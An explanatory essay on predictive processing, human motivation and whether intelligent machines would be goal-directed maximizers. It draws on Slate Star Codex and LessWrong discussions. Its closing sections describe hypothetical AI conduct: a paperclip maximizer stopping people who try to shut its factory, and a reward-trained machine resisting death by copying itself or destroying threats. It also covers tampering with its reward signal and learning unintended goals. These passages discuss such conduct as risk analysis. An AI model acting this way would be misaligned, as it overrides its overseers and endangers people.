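# entirelyuseless on predictive processing, human motivation and the goals of AI

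## Raising an arm by predicting that it will rise

Predictive processing is a theory from neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between the predictions and the actual input. The pseudonymous blogger entirelyuseless, who also comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses the theory to explain how people make decisions and what it means to want something. The blogger then applies the same model to machines and asks whether an intelligent machine would really be a goal-directed maximizer.

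A maximizer is an agent that always chooses the action it expects to produce the most of some fixed quantity. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which would choose an even chance of a hundred paperclips over a certain forty, because the gamble yields fifty on average. Discussions of such agents usually rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom formalized the thesis in his paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom's later wording in his book *Superintelligence*, which Jessica Taylor quotes, uses "more or less" to qualify both the level of intelligence and the final goal.

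According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the thesis is only that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips. It leaves open whether any researcher would want to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the name invites a much stronger reading, in which intelligence and goals are uncorrelated and a well-aligned AI is therefore very unlikely. The thesis also doesn't imply that an intelligent agent has to be a maximizer. So an account of how actual agents acquire their goals could change what we expect of machines without contradicting the thesis.

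### Predictions down, errors up

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the most ambitious version of the theory. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote a book about it, *Surfing Uncertainty*. Richard Holton observes in *Andy Clark Surfing Uncertainty* that Clark follows Friston's lead but leaves out the mathematics. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed Clark's book in September 2017 in *Book Review*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, and his step-by-step account is the easiest introduction to the theory.

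When someone sees a man in a blue uniform, a high level of the brain forms the hypothesis that he is a policeman. From that, the level below predicts which objects should be in view, the next predicts where their edges should be, and the lowest predicts what pattern of light should reach the eye. These are predictions of sensation and need not be put into words. Meanwhile, signals from the eye travel the other way, from light to edges to objects, and each level compares them with the prediction from above. It passes up only the difference, called the prediction error, and the level above either tries another hypothesis or passes the error further up. This happens several times a second.

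Neither stream is wholly reliable, so each carries an estimate of its reliability, called precision, which determines how much weight it gets. In statistics, precision is the inverse of variance. The sight of an elephant close by on a clear day has high precision, while a vague shape in distant mist has low precision. Similarly, the prediction that water will be wet has high precision, and the prediction that the stock market will go up has very little. The brain changes a weak prediction when a strong signal contradicts it, but smooths over a weak signal that contradicts a strong prediction. Alexander demonstrates this smoothing by doubling the word "the" in his paragraphs, and one commenter who was watching for the trick still missed every instance.

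Another commenter on the Slate Star Codex review, adamshrugged, objected that if everything a person knows can influence perception, the Müller-Lyer illusion should vanish once you have measured the two lines and found them equal. Yet they still look unequal. Alexander answered with a similar case, the hollow mask that looks like an ordinary face. To see the mask correctly, the brain would have to weaken its expectation that faces bulge outward, and it would then misperceive real faces. He said it was harder to explain why the brain can't make an exception for the mask alone, and could only guess that the exception might not be worth the trouble. Whatever the explanation, a person can believe one thing while the brain goes on predicting another, and this will matter when the theory is applied to decisions.

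### Moving the arm

The brain can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction or by changing the world until the prediction comes true. With vision, Alexander says, it can do little except predict better next time. With proprioception, the sense of where one's joints are, it can also move the joints. Friston calls this kind of action active inference, in which the agent moves so that its senses come to match its predictions. Clark compares action and perception using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper can either fill a basket to match a list or write a list to match what is already in the basket. Action is like filling the basket and perception is like writing the list, but both remove the same mismatch.

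Some illustrative numbers make the mechanism plainer. Suppose the brain predicts that the arm is at 90 degrees, straight out from the body, while the signals from the shoulder put it at 0, hanging down. Give the prediction a precision of 9 and the senses a precision of 1. The brain's estimate is the average of the two, each weighted by its precision:

(9 × 90 + 1 × 0) ÷ (9 + 1) = 81 degrees

The sensed position is still 0 degrees, so an error of 81 degrees remains and drives the muscles. When the arm reaches 45 degrees, with the prediction held at 90, the estimate is 85.5 and the error is 40.5. When the arm reaches 90 degrees, the prediction, the estimate and the sensed position are all equal, and the arm stops.

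Now swap the weights:

(1 × 90 + 9 × 0) ÷ (1 + 9) = 9 degrees

The brain correctly concludes that the arm is hanging almost straight down and revises its prediction to match. A second round lowers the prediction from 9 to 0.9, which nearly eliminates the error without moving the arm.

When the arm starts to move, the brain's prediction is still false, and the shoulder is sending good evidence of that. If the brain gave this evidence full weight, it would never raise the arm. Active inference therefore requires the brain to briefly discount what it feels from its own body.

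There is some evidence that brains play down the sensations they cause. Most people can't tickle themselves. In the force-matching task, which the Slate Star Codex review describes, a researcher presses on a subject and then asks the subject to press on something else with the same force. Subjects usually press too hard, probably because their own effort feels weaker than it is. Clark cites work by Shergill and colleagues suggesting that playground fights escalate for this reason, with each child honestly reporting that the other hit harder. But these results are weaker evidence for active inference than they seem, because a brain that issued ordinary motor commands, and used a copy of each to predict how the movement would feel, would damp the same sensations.

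Alexander also connects precision with dopamine, and suggests that the slow, hesitant movements of Parkinson's disease look like low motor confidence. In the arm example, the prediction would carry too little weight to raise the arm. The explanation fits the symptoms well, but doctors already knew about them.

### What the predictions replace

In Friston's version, predictions about the joints replace separate motor commands. Clark prefers the milder claim that predictions *implement* the commands. Predictions also replace efference copies, the duplicates of motor commands that many theories use to forecast the results of a movement. They replace cost functions too, which score each possible movement for such things as effort and accuracy so that the brain can choose the one with the best score. On Clark's account, the brain expects a certain flow of sensation and the body produces it, so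 the brain doesn't need to score the alternatives.

A motor command in the traditional sense specifies contractions, while a prediction specifies how the arm will feel once it is up and leaves the lower levels to find the contractions. Deiseach, a commenter on Alexander's follow-up post, could see no meaningful difference between a brain that predicts the arm will have moved and one that tells the arm to move. But with a weight on the wrist, a fixed set of contractions will fall short, whereas a prediction leaves an error that keeps driving the muscles. The objection that only the vocabulary has changed is harder to answer for cost functions. If the brain expects smooth, economical movements, it still has a preference for smoothness and economy, in the form of an expectation instead of the score an engineer would have written. Any argument that a predictor cannot be a maximizer has to account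 for that preference.

Friston states the whole theory in terms of one quantity, free energy, which Alexander (2018), in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, later gave a post of its own. A commenter named Eli set out the relation compactly under the earlier follow-up:

free energy = divergence + surprisal

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the input's probability under the agent's model, so less probable input has higher surprisal. Divergence measures how far the agent's working beliefs are from those that exact inference would produce. Divergence is never negative, so free energy is never below surprisal, which is why Friston can describe free energy as an upper bound on surprise.

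Suppose the feeling of a hanging arm has a probability of one in eight under the model, which makes 3 bits of surprisal, and that the agent's beliefs are off by 1 bit. Free energy is then 4 bits. Better inference can bring it down to 3 and no further. To do better than that the agent has to get different input, say by raising the arm to a position whose feeling has a probability of one half, and then surprisal falls to 1 bit. So both ways of removing an error reappear in the equation, perception working on the first term and action on the second. (The second also lets in the dark room problem, the objection that an agent of this kind would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.)

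### Thermostats

Alexander's follow-up on Slate Star Codex, *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, appeared a day after the review and compares the theory with an older one from William Powers's *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers saw the nervous system as a stack of controllers, each of which works rather like a thermostat. Each controller has a set point for some perception and acts until the perception reaches it, and higher controllers determine the set points of lower ones. The arm rises in the same way whether the 90 degrees is called a set point or a prediction.

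Alexander concluded that Powers had developed an approximation of predictive processing before the theory itself existed. He thought the approximation was good for muscles and posture but poor at the highest levels of the hierarchy, where Powers had controllers for quantities like love or communism. He argued that a prediction can specify a whole plan, while a set point only fixes the amount of something.

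The commenter vaniver disagreed about which theory deserved the credit. Predictive processing and perceptual control looked basically isomorphic to vaniver, who thought control was better motivated because it can explain why eating is rewarding, which the mere reduction of surprise cannot. It is also hard to find an observation that would distinguish the two theories. Hypnotists report that they can get people to expect an arm to rise on its own, and that it then rises. Vaniver put the probability of this observation at about 0.99 under predictive processing and 0.98 under perceptual control, so it shifts the odds toward predictive processing by only roughly one percent.

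In the same Slate Star Codex thread, a controls engineer inferred that if the brain is control systems all the way up, it must maximize a single measure of goodness at the highest level. Vaniver replied that this follows only if there is a single loop at the top, and that people who hold Powers's theory usually suppose there are several. One could add that a controller stops when it reaches its target. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating off at 20, and the arm stops at 90, whereas a maximizer of warmth would keep the boiler running. Even if we describe the thermostat as maximizing its closeness to 20 degrees, that quantity has a maximum, which an ordinary boiler can reach.

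In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander also doubted that predictive processing fits naturally with embodiment, the idea that much of what we credit to the brain happens in the rest of the body. For example, a foot flinches from something sharp before the brain could have decided anything. Clark is eager to find embodiment in the theory, but Alexander says it describes a brain that is embodied in some ways and not in others. That seems right about the arm. Muscles and joints help turn an expected feeling into a movement, but the 90 degrees came from a model in the head, as did the weights that determined whether the arm would move.

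### From limbs to decisions

The commenter srconstantin pointed out that the theory, as Alexander had presented it, covered little beyond perception and movement, and left out symbolic logic and the emotions. Alexander agreed that Clark's book concentrates on the senses and the motor system. He thought the brain probably uses the same machinery for reasoning, but said that someone still needed to make the case for this.

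Another commenter on the Slate Star Codex review went further and said that decisions in general are self-fulfilling prophecies, because believing that you are going to do something causes you to do it. Sam Reuben objected that New Year's resolutions don't seem to fulfil themselves. He also denied that believing is anything like willing. He argued that willing your arm to rise makes it rise, but merely believing that it will rise doesn't, though it may still rise if you go on to will it or if something else pushes it up.

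The theory can answer part of this objection. The prediction that lifts an arm is the motor program itself, rather than an idle thought that the arm might go up. The brain unpacks it level by level into joint angles and muscle tensions, and gives it high precision. "I shall go running in January" doesn't specify any joint movements for today. As the Müller-Lyer lines showed, a firm high-level belief can also have no effect at lower levels. Still, imagining a movement sometimes seems close to starting it. Thibaut, another commenter, suggested that people who are afraid of heights often feel an urge to jump because they are vividly anticipating the fall.

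But if most beliefs about what one will do don't move the body, then "decisions are predictions" explains very little until someone says which predictions get enough precision to do so, and how they get it. The 9 and the 1 in the worked example were stipulated, but in a person something has to set them, and the obvious candidate is what the person wants.

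## Desire as prediction, and why people do not stay in a dark room

A reader of Alexander's 2018 post on Friston gave an example of how a decision could be a prediction that makes itself true. Someone hands you a green ball and asks which of several boxes it will be under in ten seconds. You can answer correctly at once, because it will be under whichever box you choose. The reader thought hunger worked in much the same way. You think eating would be good, and you believe you are someone who does what is obviously good for you, so you come to expect that you will eat. If the pizza is still at the shop, eating it involves driving there, which involves getting off the couch, so the first thing you expect is to stand up.

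Another reader replied that the expectations are unnecessary, since deciding to get up is enough to make a person get up. The story also begins with the thought that eating would be good, which isn't a prediction.

A person can also predict what they will do without deciding to do it. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy, has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. It would be odd to call that prediction a decision not to write it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, calls such cases unhappy and concentrates on happy ones, in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. She keeps prediction and decision distinct but thinks they constantly interact, since a good decision often depends on a forecast of one's own behavior, such as whether one is likely to choke under pressure. The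 green ball is a happy case. An onlooker who knew you well might make the same prediction, but it wouldn't cause the ball to move.

A defender of the theory can answer that only your prediction has a route to your muscles, and enough precision to use it.

### Hunger as an error

If wants set that precision, the theory needs wants in addition to predictions. Some of its defenders deny this, saying that a want is just a prediction that the brain weights more heavily than the contrary evidence. *Beyond Desire* (2020) describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs", meaning what a system expects before new evidence arrives. It treats belief and desire as the same kind of state, which works as a belief when the evidence outweighs it and as a desire when it outweighs the evidence. On this view, a hungry rat expects to be well fed soon, so it expects to press the lever that delivers food, and so it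 presses the lever.

In Alexander's human version, the brain "predicts" a mouth full of delicious food, finds the mouth empty, and registers an error that only eating will remove. He thinks a good deal of basic neuroscience supports this. One of his readers reported that seeing a chocolate bar in a shop brought on a faint taste of chocolate and a strong wish to buy the bar. That is suggestive, but someone who simply wanted chocolate would probably imagine the taste too.

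The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whom Alexander quotes, calls the simple version of this "clearly nuts". When Schwarz reaches for a slice of pizza, he knows that he isn't eating it yet, and this knowledge and his desire for the slice together explain why he reaches. He also needs to know where the slice and his arm are to pick it up. A brain that represented the pizza as already in his mouth would have trouble doing this. The arm example has the same problem, because the brain's best estimate put the arm at 81 degrees while it was hanging at 0, and such an inaccurate estimate is a poor guide for steering the arm around a lamp.

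Alexander's readers tried two repairs. One was to move the prediction slightly into the future, to "I am about to eat". The other was to assign the prediction to some module well below conscious thought, which compares a model of the world in which pizza is in the mouth with a separate model based on the senses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Minimizing Motivated Beliefs* makes a distinction that helps with the second repair. The commenter agrees that people's concrete beliefs involve many involuntary things, but doesn't think we should define belief by them. So, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, a person's brain could "predict" pizza while the person correctly believed that there was none.

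However, a brain with one model of how things are and another of how they are to be has something very like a belief and something very like a desire. Schwarz reaches the same conclusion. Reading Friston more closely, he finds that the theory allows two probability functions, one for the system's beliefs about the present and one for its goals. He considers this version much more plausible and much less revolutionary, because perception and action no longer reduce the same quantity and only pose similar mathematical problems.

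Writers on predictive processing don't always separate this version from the one in *Beyond Desire*, and the difference matters when new evidence arrives. For example, a driver may fasten her seat belt even though she expects no crash. In the single-state version, her aversion to injury is a strong expectation of staying unhurt. If she learns that crashes are more common than she had thought, injury should become less surprising to her and so less worth avoiding. But she would probably pull the strap tighter. A single number can't represent both how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, whereas a system with separate beliefs and goals can raise its estimate of the likelihood without changing how bad it considers the injury.

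### The dark room

Schwarz also asks where the hallucinated pizza comes from in the simple version. If it were a glitch in perception, it would be a miraculous coincidence that people mostly hallucinate things that are pleasant and good for them. And if nothing supplies such hallucinations, why don't we sit still in a dark room until we die? In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone frame the objection as one about hacking, in which an agent whose core aim is to minimize prediction error can cheat by moving somewhere highly predictable. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Alexander's post quotes a paper by Friston, which says that friends and colleagues "invariably" respond this way when they first meet the idea.

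Vaniver extended the objection in the Slate Star Codex thread on perceptual control. Surprisal is never negative, so no observation can lower an agent's total. Ten observations, each with a probability of one half, add 10 bits in total. An agent that observes nothing adds no surprisal, so an agent that only minimized surprisal would be better off dead.

Friston's first answer is that surprise depends on the creature. He discussed the problem with Clark and the information theorist Christopher Thornton in a 2012 paper written as a three-way conversation. According to Neuroelectrics' *The Dark Room*, every living thing evolved in a particular niche and has expectations that come from it. Human beings expect to eat, drink and meet other people, so staying in the dark becomes more surprising the longer it lasts. Death is even more surprising, because it takes the body far outside the narrow range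 of temperatures and heart rates found in living people.

Some arithmetic shows what this answer needs. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, describe agents, under simplifying assumptions, as minimizing a weighted sum of prediction errors. Imagine an agent with two sources of error, the bustle outdoors and its own hunger. Outdoors it can eat whenever it likes, and the bustle adds a steady 10 to the total. In the dark room the bustle adds nothing, but the hunger error grows by 1 every hour and has a weight of 4:

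total after *t* hours in the room = 4 × *t*

After one hour the total is 4, so the agent does better to stay. After three hours it is 12, so the agent does better to leave. This fits the fact that people pay for an hour in a dark, silent flotation tank and come out relaxed. But if the weight on hunger were 0.1, the agent would stay for a hundred hours. The weight has the effect we would ordinarily attribute to the strength of the agent's desire for food.

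Evolution plausibly set the weight, since animals that took too little notice of hunger left fewer descendants. This answers Schwarz's question about where the hallucinations come from, but most biologists would explain the origin of desires the same way, so it doesn't favor predictions over desires. One of Alexander's readers asked about somebody who had spent a whole life in the dark room. Such a person would presumably have learned to expect darkness but would still want dinner, and the theory can explain the difference only if some expectations are open to revision and others aren't.

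Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) titled their reply to Sun and Firestone *Controlled Optimism*, and an expectation of food that persists through hunger can fairly be called optimistic. If it is an ordinary prediction, a long famine should weaken it, and starving people should gradually stop wanting to eat. If no evidence can weaken it, it isn't much like a belief. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also thinks the dark room problem presents the theory with a dilemma.

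### Turning on the light

Friston's other answer, from an interview that Alexander quotes, is that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. He treats the room here as highly uncertain, whereas Sun and Firestone's objection depends on its being highly predictable. Both descriptions are correct. Suppose a chair is equally likely to be in any of eight places in the room. In the dark, the visual input is certain to be black, so it carries 0 bits of surprisal, but the chair's position is uncertain by 3 bits. When the light goes on, seeing the chair in one of those places carries 3 bits of surprisal and reduces the uncertainty about its position to 0.

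So flicking the switch raises surprise and lowers uncertainty. Alexander complains that much of what he read switches between making one's model accurate, which sounds like curiosity, and avoiding surprise, which sounds like the dark room. In the interview, Friston uses *expected* free energy, which takes into account what an action would reveal. This gives the agent a reason to press the switch by making information worth having, but the original objection was about an agent that only wanted to avoid error.

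Alexander has a broader difficulty with the claim that reducing uncertainty is the only human motive. A neuroscientist assured him that he had not misread the interview and that this really was the claim, but people also feel moved by money, sex, friendship and altruism. If the claim were true, he asks, why would anyone care more about what a relationship with a particular attractive person would be like than about the middle letter of the Bible? He does see some appeal in the idea, since people say they are attracted to someone mysterious, and desire often revives with a new partner. But one reader observed that we would expect the same facts if curiosity were just one pleasure among many and faded as the person became familiar.

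The interviewers suggested to Friston that people may like a moderate amount of uncertainty. In some experiments, people are happiest with puzzles that look confusing at first but turn out to have a hidden order, and less happy with material that is either easy or hopeless. Friston disagreed. He thinks people enjoy uncertainty that they can resolve, so a world with nothing left to find out is boring and a completely unpredictable one is joyless. This explains the puzzle results well enough, but it doesn't explain why people have little interest in the middle letter of the Bible, which anyone with a text file can find in a minute.

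*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark room problem into three concerns: whether the theory can specify a niche other than the dark room, whether it can explain exploring and exploiting within that niche, and whether it has any empirical content when it covers so much. Friston's two answers deal with the niche and with exploration. They make the concern about content worse, because we can explain a person's leaving the room by saying she expected dinner, or her staying by saying she expected rest. Friston himself says that the free energy principle, like Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, can't be falsified, and that we can only ask whether measurable systems conform to it. A reader of Alexander's suggested that evidence of the brain handling curiosity and hunger by radically different kinds of information processing would count against a single motive, since they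 would then probably not be one drive. Experiments could bear on that claim, so it gives the account more content than the statement that we also, somewhere, predict whatever we want.

### Whether a person has one list of wants

Alexander grants that there must in some sense be a single human motivation. When Paris of Troy chooses between power, fame and sex, some part of his mind must convert the three into a common currency. On this view, only the choice of currency makes Friston's theory strange.

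The blogger entirelyuseless doesn't think people are so orderly. The evidence is a set of LessWrong comments under the name entirelyuseless2, rather than the blog, and they discuss preferences and probabilities but not prediction error. One comment replies to someone who had described a list of all our desires, in order of importance, for every situation. That amounts to saying we have a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes we prefer. Entirelyuseless says this is false, and that although there may be a table that pairs each situation with what a person would do in it, the table will show the person sometimes preferring A to B and sometimes B to A, for no coherent reason.

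No fixed set of numbers can rank A above B and also B above A. One could keep the utility function by counting A on Tuesday and A on Wednesday as different outcomes, but then any behavior would maximize some utility function. Paris's choice doesn't refute the blogger either, because he has to compare the three offers only once, and the values he used to compare them could have changed by the next morning.

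The blogger entirelyuseless also argues from physics. Even if an electron prefers what it is going to do, the argument goes, an electron in China has no preference about which comment someone writes on LessWrong. Its local preferences therefore don't add up to a coherent preference over everything, and the same is true of human beings for the same reasons. This argument is weaker, because a pocket calculator can do long division even though no single transistor in it can. The electron example does show that it is easy to call an action a preference, and that many local "preferences" needn't amount to a view about the whole world. The same caution applies to calling an action a prediction.

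In another comment, entirelyuseless2 extends the point to beliefs. When someone says a man is "about 6 feet tall", the man has a more exact height that the speaker has left out. But when someone says the sky is blue, there is no exact probability to leave out, and a person pressed for a number is mostly making it up. This is awkward for any theory that treats desires as weighted probabilities. Neurons that control an arm may well encode something close to a precision of 9, but it is much less clear that a wish to change careers involves any such number.

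The blogger does think that people can make their preferences less inconsistent, and says that there are two ways of going about it. The test case is a mugger who has no weapon and promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. Suppose you give the promise a probability of one in a trillion, and he offers a quadrillion units of whatever you value:

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 units

If your utility function has no upper bound and the wallet is worth less than 1,000 units to you, you hand it over. If nothing can ever be worth more than a million units to you, the mugger's promise is worth a millionth of a unit, and you keep the wallet. The blogger entirelyuseless thinks that agreeing to the mugging is insane and that people should therefore choose the bounded function. This makes them more consistent and more normal, without making them want an unlimited amount of anything. Because entirelyuseless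 rejects the view that good and evil are arbitrary in themselves and depend only on human preference, normality here is more than a matter of taste.

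## The paperclip maximizer and the case against it

entirelyuseless holds that people have no consistent set of wants. If that is true, and if people act largely on what they have learned to expect of themselves, then a machine that learned to act the same way might not have consistent wants either. A reader of Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) describes a crude machine of this kind. Developers showed a blank neural network hundreds of thousands of hours of driving until it could predict what a good driver would do next. A car that acted on the predictions drove fairly well, though not as well as cars with laser sensors and hand-written rules. It kept to its lane because drivers do, and nobody had to give it a quantity to maximize.

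The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, judges every action by how many paperclips it expects the action to produce. If running a factory would yield 1,000 paperclips and closing it would yield none, the maximizer runs the factory. If someone tries to close the factory, the maximizer stops them, because it considers people only in terms of their effect on the number of paperclips.

### Listing the options

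A paperclip maximizer would be dangerous if it could find the actions that turn the world into paperclips, whether or not we called it intelligent. But finding those actions is hard. If the machine has ten possible actions at each step and plans twenty steps ahead, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Any real machine has to ignore nearly all of its options, so it needs to learn which ones are promising. It might learn this from paperclip counts alone, or by imitating people, in which case it could pick up some of their other habits too.

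AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows that a machine can manage this in at least one domain. Go has far too many continuations for any computer to list, yet the program reliably finds moves that win. An article published by the Future of Life Institute uses AlphaGo as a model of a smart paperclip maximizer. The purpose of some of AlphaGo's moves becomes clear only later in the game, so we understand them best through the win they lead to, as if the program were a time machine, although it computes them in the ordinary way. You could improve on the explanation "it played there because that leads to a win" only by predicting some systematic departure from winning play, which would be a weakness in the program.

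So learned judgment can serve a single goal extremely well. However, the rules of Go supply the legal moves and the definition of a win, and no opponent can persuade the program that losing would be better. A paperclip maximizer in the outside world would have to learn what counts as a paperclip, and it would encounter arguments against making paperclips.

### Telling the machine to stop

Another comment under Cannell's essay describes how someone might persuade a paperclip maximizer to stop. A machine must understand abstract concepts to pass even simple tests of intelligence, such as holding a conversation, so it will understand someone who says that it would be good for it to stop making paperclips. Suppose the speaker has already told it 100 billion things, and the machine has verified that each was at least 99.999 percent likely to be true. It will almost certainly believe this claim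 too, and so it will stop. The commenter thinks that anything unable to follow this simple process isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense.

The speaker's record is a little less decisive than it looks. At that level of certainty, as many as a million of the 100 billion statements could be false. If the machine initially assigned odds of a million to one against the new claim, testimony that shifted those odds by a factor of 100,000 would still leave them at ten to one against.

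The phrase "good for you" is harder to interpret. It could mean that stopping would serve the machine's own goal, perhaps because its owners will otherwise scrap it. A maximizer might well believe that and stop, but it would start again as soon as the owners lost interest. The phrase could also mean that stopping is worthwhile whatever the machine's goal is. A maximizer could believe this too without changing its behavior, because running the factory would still produce 1,000 paperclips and closing it would produce none.

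The commenter admits that the machine might dismiss the claim as absurd, but doesn't expect it to, because abstract reasoners seem to treat claims about what is good much as they treat other facts. The argument would suit entirelyuseless, who also denies that good and evil are arbitrary. Still, treating goodness as a fact would only lead the machine to believe the claim, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief can move anyone to act.

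*Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, calls this the motivating belief objection. If grasping certain moral facts is enough to motivate an agent, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally. Whether that would be safe for human beings depends on what the moral facts are. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate by themselves, but Bostrom doesn't rely on this. One of his replies is that even if some beliefs did motivate by themselves, the orthogonality thesis would still hold, provided that an agent's final goal was overwhelming.

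Arbital's argument is about ability. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special intellectual difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produced more. Under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an agent pursuing paperclips for their own sake would face no extra difficulty either. The example shows that any capable mind could do this reasoning. But we would be making paperclips for the money, and would presumably stop when the aliens stopped paying, so it is less clear that we can learn anything from it about a mind that wants only paperclips.

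The predictive account of desire suggests how a belief about what is good could lead to action. In the hunger example from Alexander's reader, you get off the couch partly because you believe that you do what is obviously good for you. A machine that believed the same about itself would expect to stop making paperclips, and that expectation would make it stop. But a machine that has always made paperclips, even when people begged it not to, has little reason to believe this about itself and excellent evidence that it will go on making them. Prediction by itself favors what the machine usually does over what is good. The commenter's argument works better for a machine that has learned to act from people who mostly try to do what they call good.

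### Writing the goal in

The comment also makes a more practical argument, which doesn't depend on persuading the machine. It claims that human beings have an extremely simple value system and learn everything else. The AIs we can feasibly build will probably be similar, with built-in values much simpler than "maximize paperclips". It may therefore be almost impossible to program that goal directly, and even harder to program a machine to maximize human utility. On this view, the orthogonality thesis may be true of all possible minds but false in practice.

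The claim about human beings comes from Cannell's theory that the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learning system, rather than as parts that evolution specialized for particular tasks. Researchers who rewired ferrets' brains used electrodes to confirm that the auditory cortex was processing vision. Brain scans show that blind people who navigate by echoes use visual regions to do so. A critic in the comments pointed out that the same regions specialize in the same tasks across people and even across species, and that damage to some of them causes lasting, specific problems such as face blindness. Cannell answered that location could explain much of this. The visual cortex, for example, may become visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes.

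The ferrets are good evidence that a piece of cortex can learn a job it doesn't usually do. They are much weaker evidence about values, since an animal could learn to see with its auditory cortex and still be born with an elaborate set of likes and fears. Cannell had written in his essay that infants' emotions seem to reduce to a single scale from happy to sad. When a reader objected that surprise, fear and embarrassment also appear very early, Cannell accepted surprise and fear and doubted only embarrassment. He also thinks the brain's reward system depends on the body in ways that are probably complex. So the human value system may be small compared with everything a person learns, but calling it "extremely simple" looks like an exaggeration.

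The practical argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration. If a machine hasn't yet learned what a paperclip is, a programmer can't write "maximize paperclips" into it, because nothing in the machine represents paperclips. Cannell agrees that direct programming doesn't really apply to such a machine, but he doesn't think this limits which goals it can have. In his view, its designers would give it a rough initial utility function and then train it in just the right way. Evolution produced humans who roughly follow the goal "be fruitful and multiply", so he thinks engineers could probably produce a machine that follows the goal "be fruitful and multiply paperclips".

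"Roughly" matters here, because people who are supposed to reproduce also use contraception. Another of Cannell's readers explains how such gaps arise. A learner acquires the behavior that earned the most reward during training, but that behavior may earn nothing when its surroundings change. A company that tried to train a paperclip maximizer could end up with a machine that pursues some other feature of its training, such as full boxes or the sound of the wire cutter. That machine might still maximize something, though not what its makers intended, or it might just have a set of habits learned in the factory.

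Cannell's whole theory also implies more than entirelyuseless would want to accept. Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one that keeps improving itself with regard to a utility function, which he identifies with its reward system. A person built like that could still prefer A to B on Tuesday and B to A on Wednesday, because the reward system would train the person's habits without using a complete ranking of outcomes. But the person would still have a utility function of a sort underlying these inconsistent preferences, and so would a machine of the same design. A commenter on *Beyond Reinforcement Learning* argues similarly that if predictive processing can do whatever ordinary training methods do, including instilling long-term goals, it poses no obstacle to the orthogonality thesis.

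### Impossible, unlikely or hard to program

None of this shows that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. With unlimited computing power and a good enough model of the world, even the program that lists every plan would work. The argument about telling the machine to stop comes closest to ruling it out, but it would succeed only if no mind could believe that stopping was good and still carry on, which the commenter doesn't claim.

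The premises support the conclusion that nobody can simply type the goal into a machine that learns its concepts. This conclusion is compatible with two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* argues that if humans can build human-level AIs, we can build them with any goal, and a goal instilled by training would count. Arbital's strong form is also compatible, because a goal that is hard to give an agent isn't necessarily hard for the agent to pursue.

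When a reader asked how likely we were to create a dangerous paperclip maximizer while aiming for something else, Cannell answered "pretty unlikely", because the goal is relatively complicated and so hard to specify. This is a better reason to doubt that someone would build one by accident than to doubt that a determined group could build something close to one on purpose, at least if his own account of training is right.

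Both sides need an argument about how likely unfriendly AI is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that unfriendly AI isn't likely just because it is possible. Armstrong would consider his paper a success if it forced opponents of orthogonality to give positive arguments for their view instead of treating it as the default. The difficulty of programming goals is such an argument, but it counts much more against a paperclip maximizer than against unfriendly goals in general.

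*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* questions whether a paperclip maximizer would remain one once it was running. It grants that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but it rejects the expectation that a machine able to reflect on itself and improve itself would stay bound to some thin goal that emerged during its training. A machine that gave up paperclips could still adopt a goal just as bad for us, and the essay doesn't claim that such machines would be safe.

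### Simpler goals than paperclips

Cannell argues that if simple goals are the easiest to build in, we should worry about goals that are both simple and dangerous. Maximizing knowledge is probably much easier to specify than anything friendly to human beings, and so is maximizing an agent's future freedom of action, a goal proposed by the researcher Alexander Wissner-Gross. Cannell thinks both would probably produce very dangerous agents. He expects the most likely kind of dangerous machine to resemble a sociopath, like the robot in the film *Ex Machina*.

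Another commenter argued that any machine trained by reward will try to preserve itself, since it can collect no reward once it is dead. It might copy itself, destroy anything with the slightest chance of being a threat, or hoard energy for the end of the universe. Someone else pointed out that it might instead tamper with its own reward signal. If every plan then scored infinity, the machine would have no reason to choose one over another and would be more or less inert. The first commenter was still worried, because a machine trained to predict its reward further and further ahead might still care about surviving to receive it. Which of them is right depends on how the machine plans, which we can't infer just from knowing that it seeks reward.

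One participant noticed that machine learning researchers often dismiss the paperclip story by arguing that nobody will program a general AI's goals directly. The participant thought this objection was fair but missed the point, because most of the standard arguments about AI risk would still apply to a machine that learned its goals. In particular, it would still be hard to specify what humans value, whether in code or through training.

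A skeptic in the thread doubted that a near miss would be so terrible, since people's values differ and we are all near misses to each other. Cannell replied that a machine modeled on the brain could go wrong if its altruism failed or covered too few people. If it cared only about its creator, for instance, it might behave oddly once the creator died. The skeptic also doubted that a machine needs all of human value, which includes paranoia, supreme ambition and tribal loyalty. We want a self-driving car to take us where we ask, rather than guess where we want to go.

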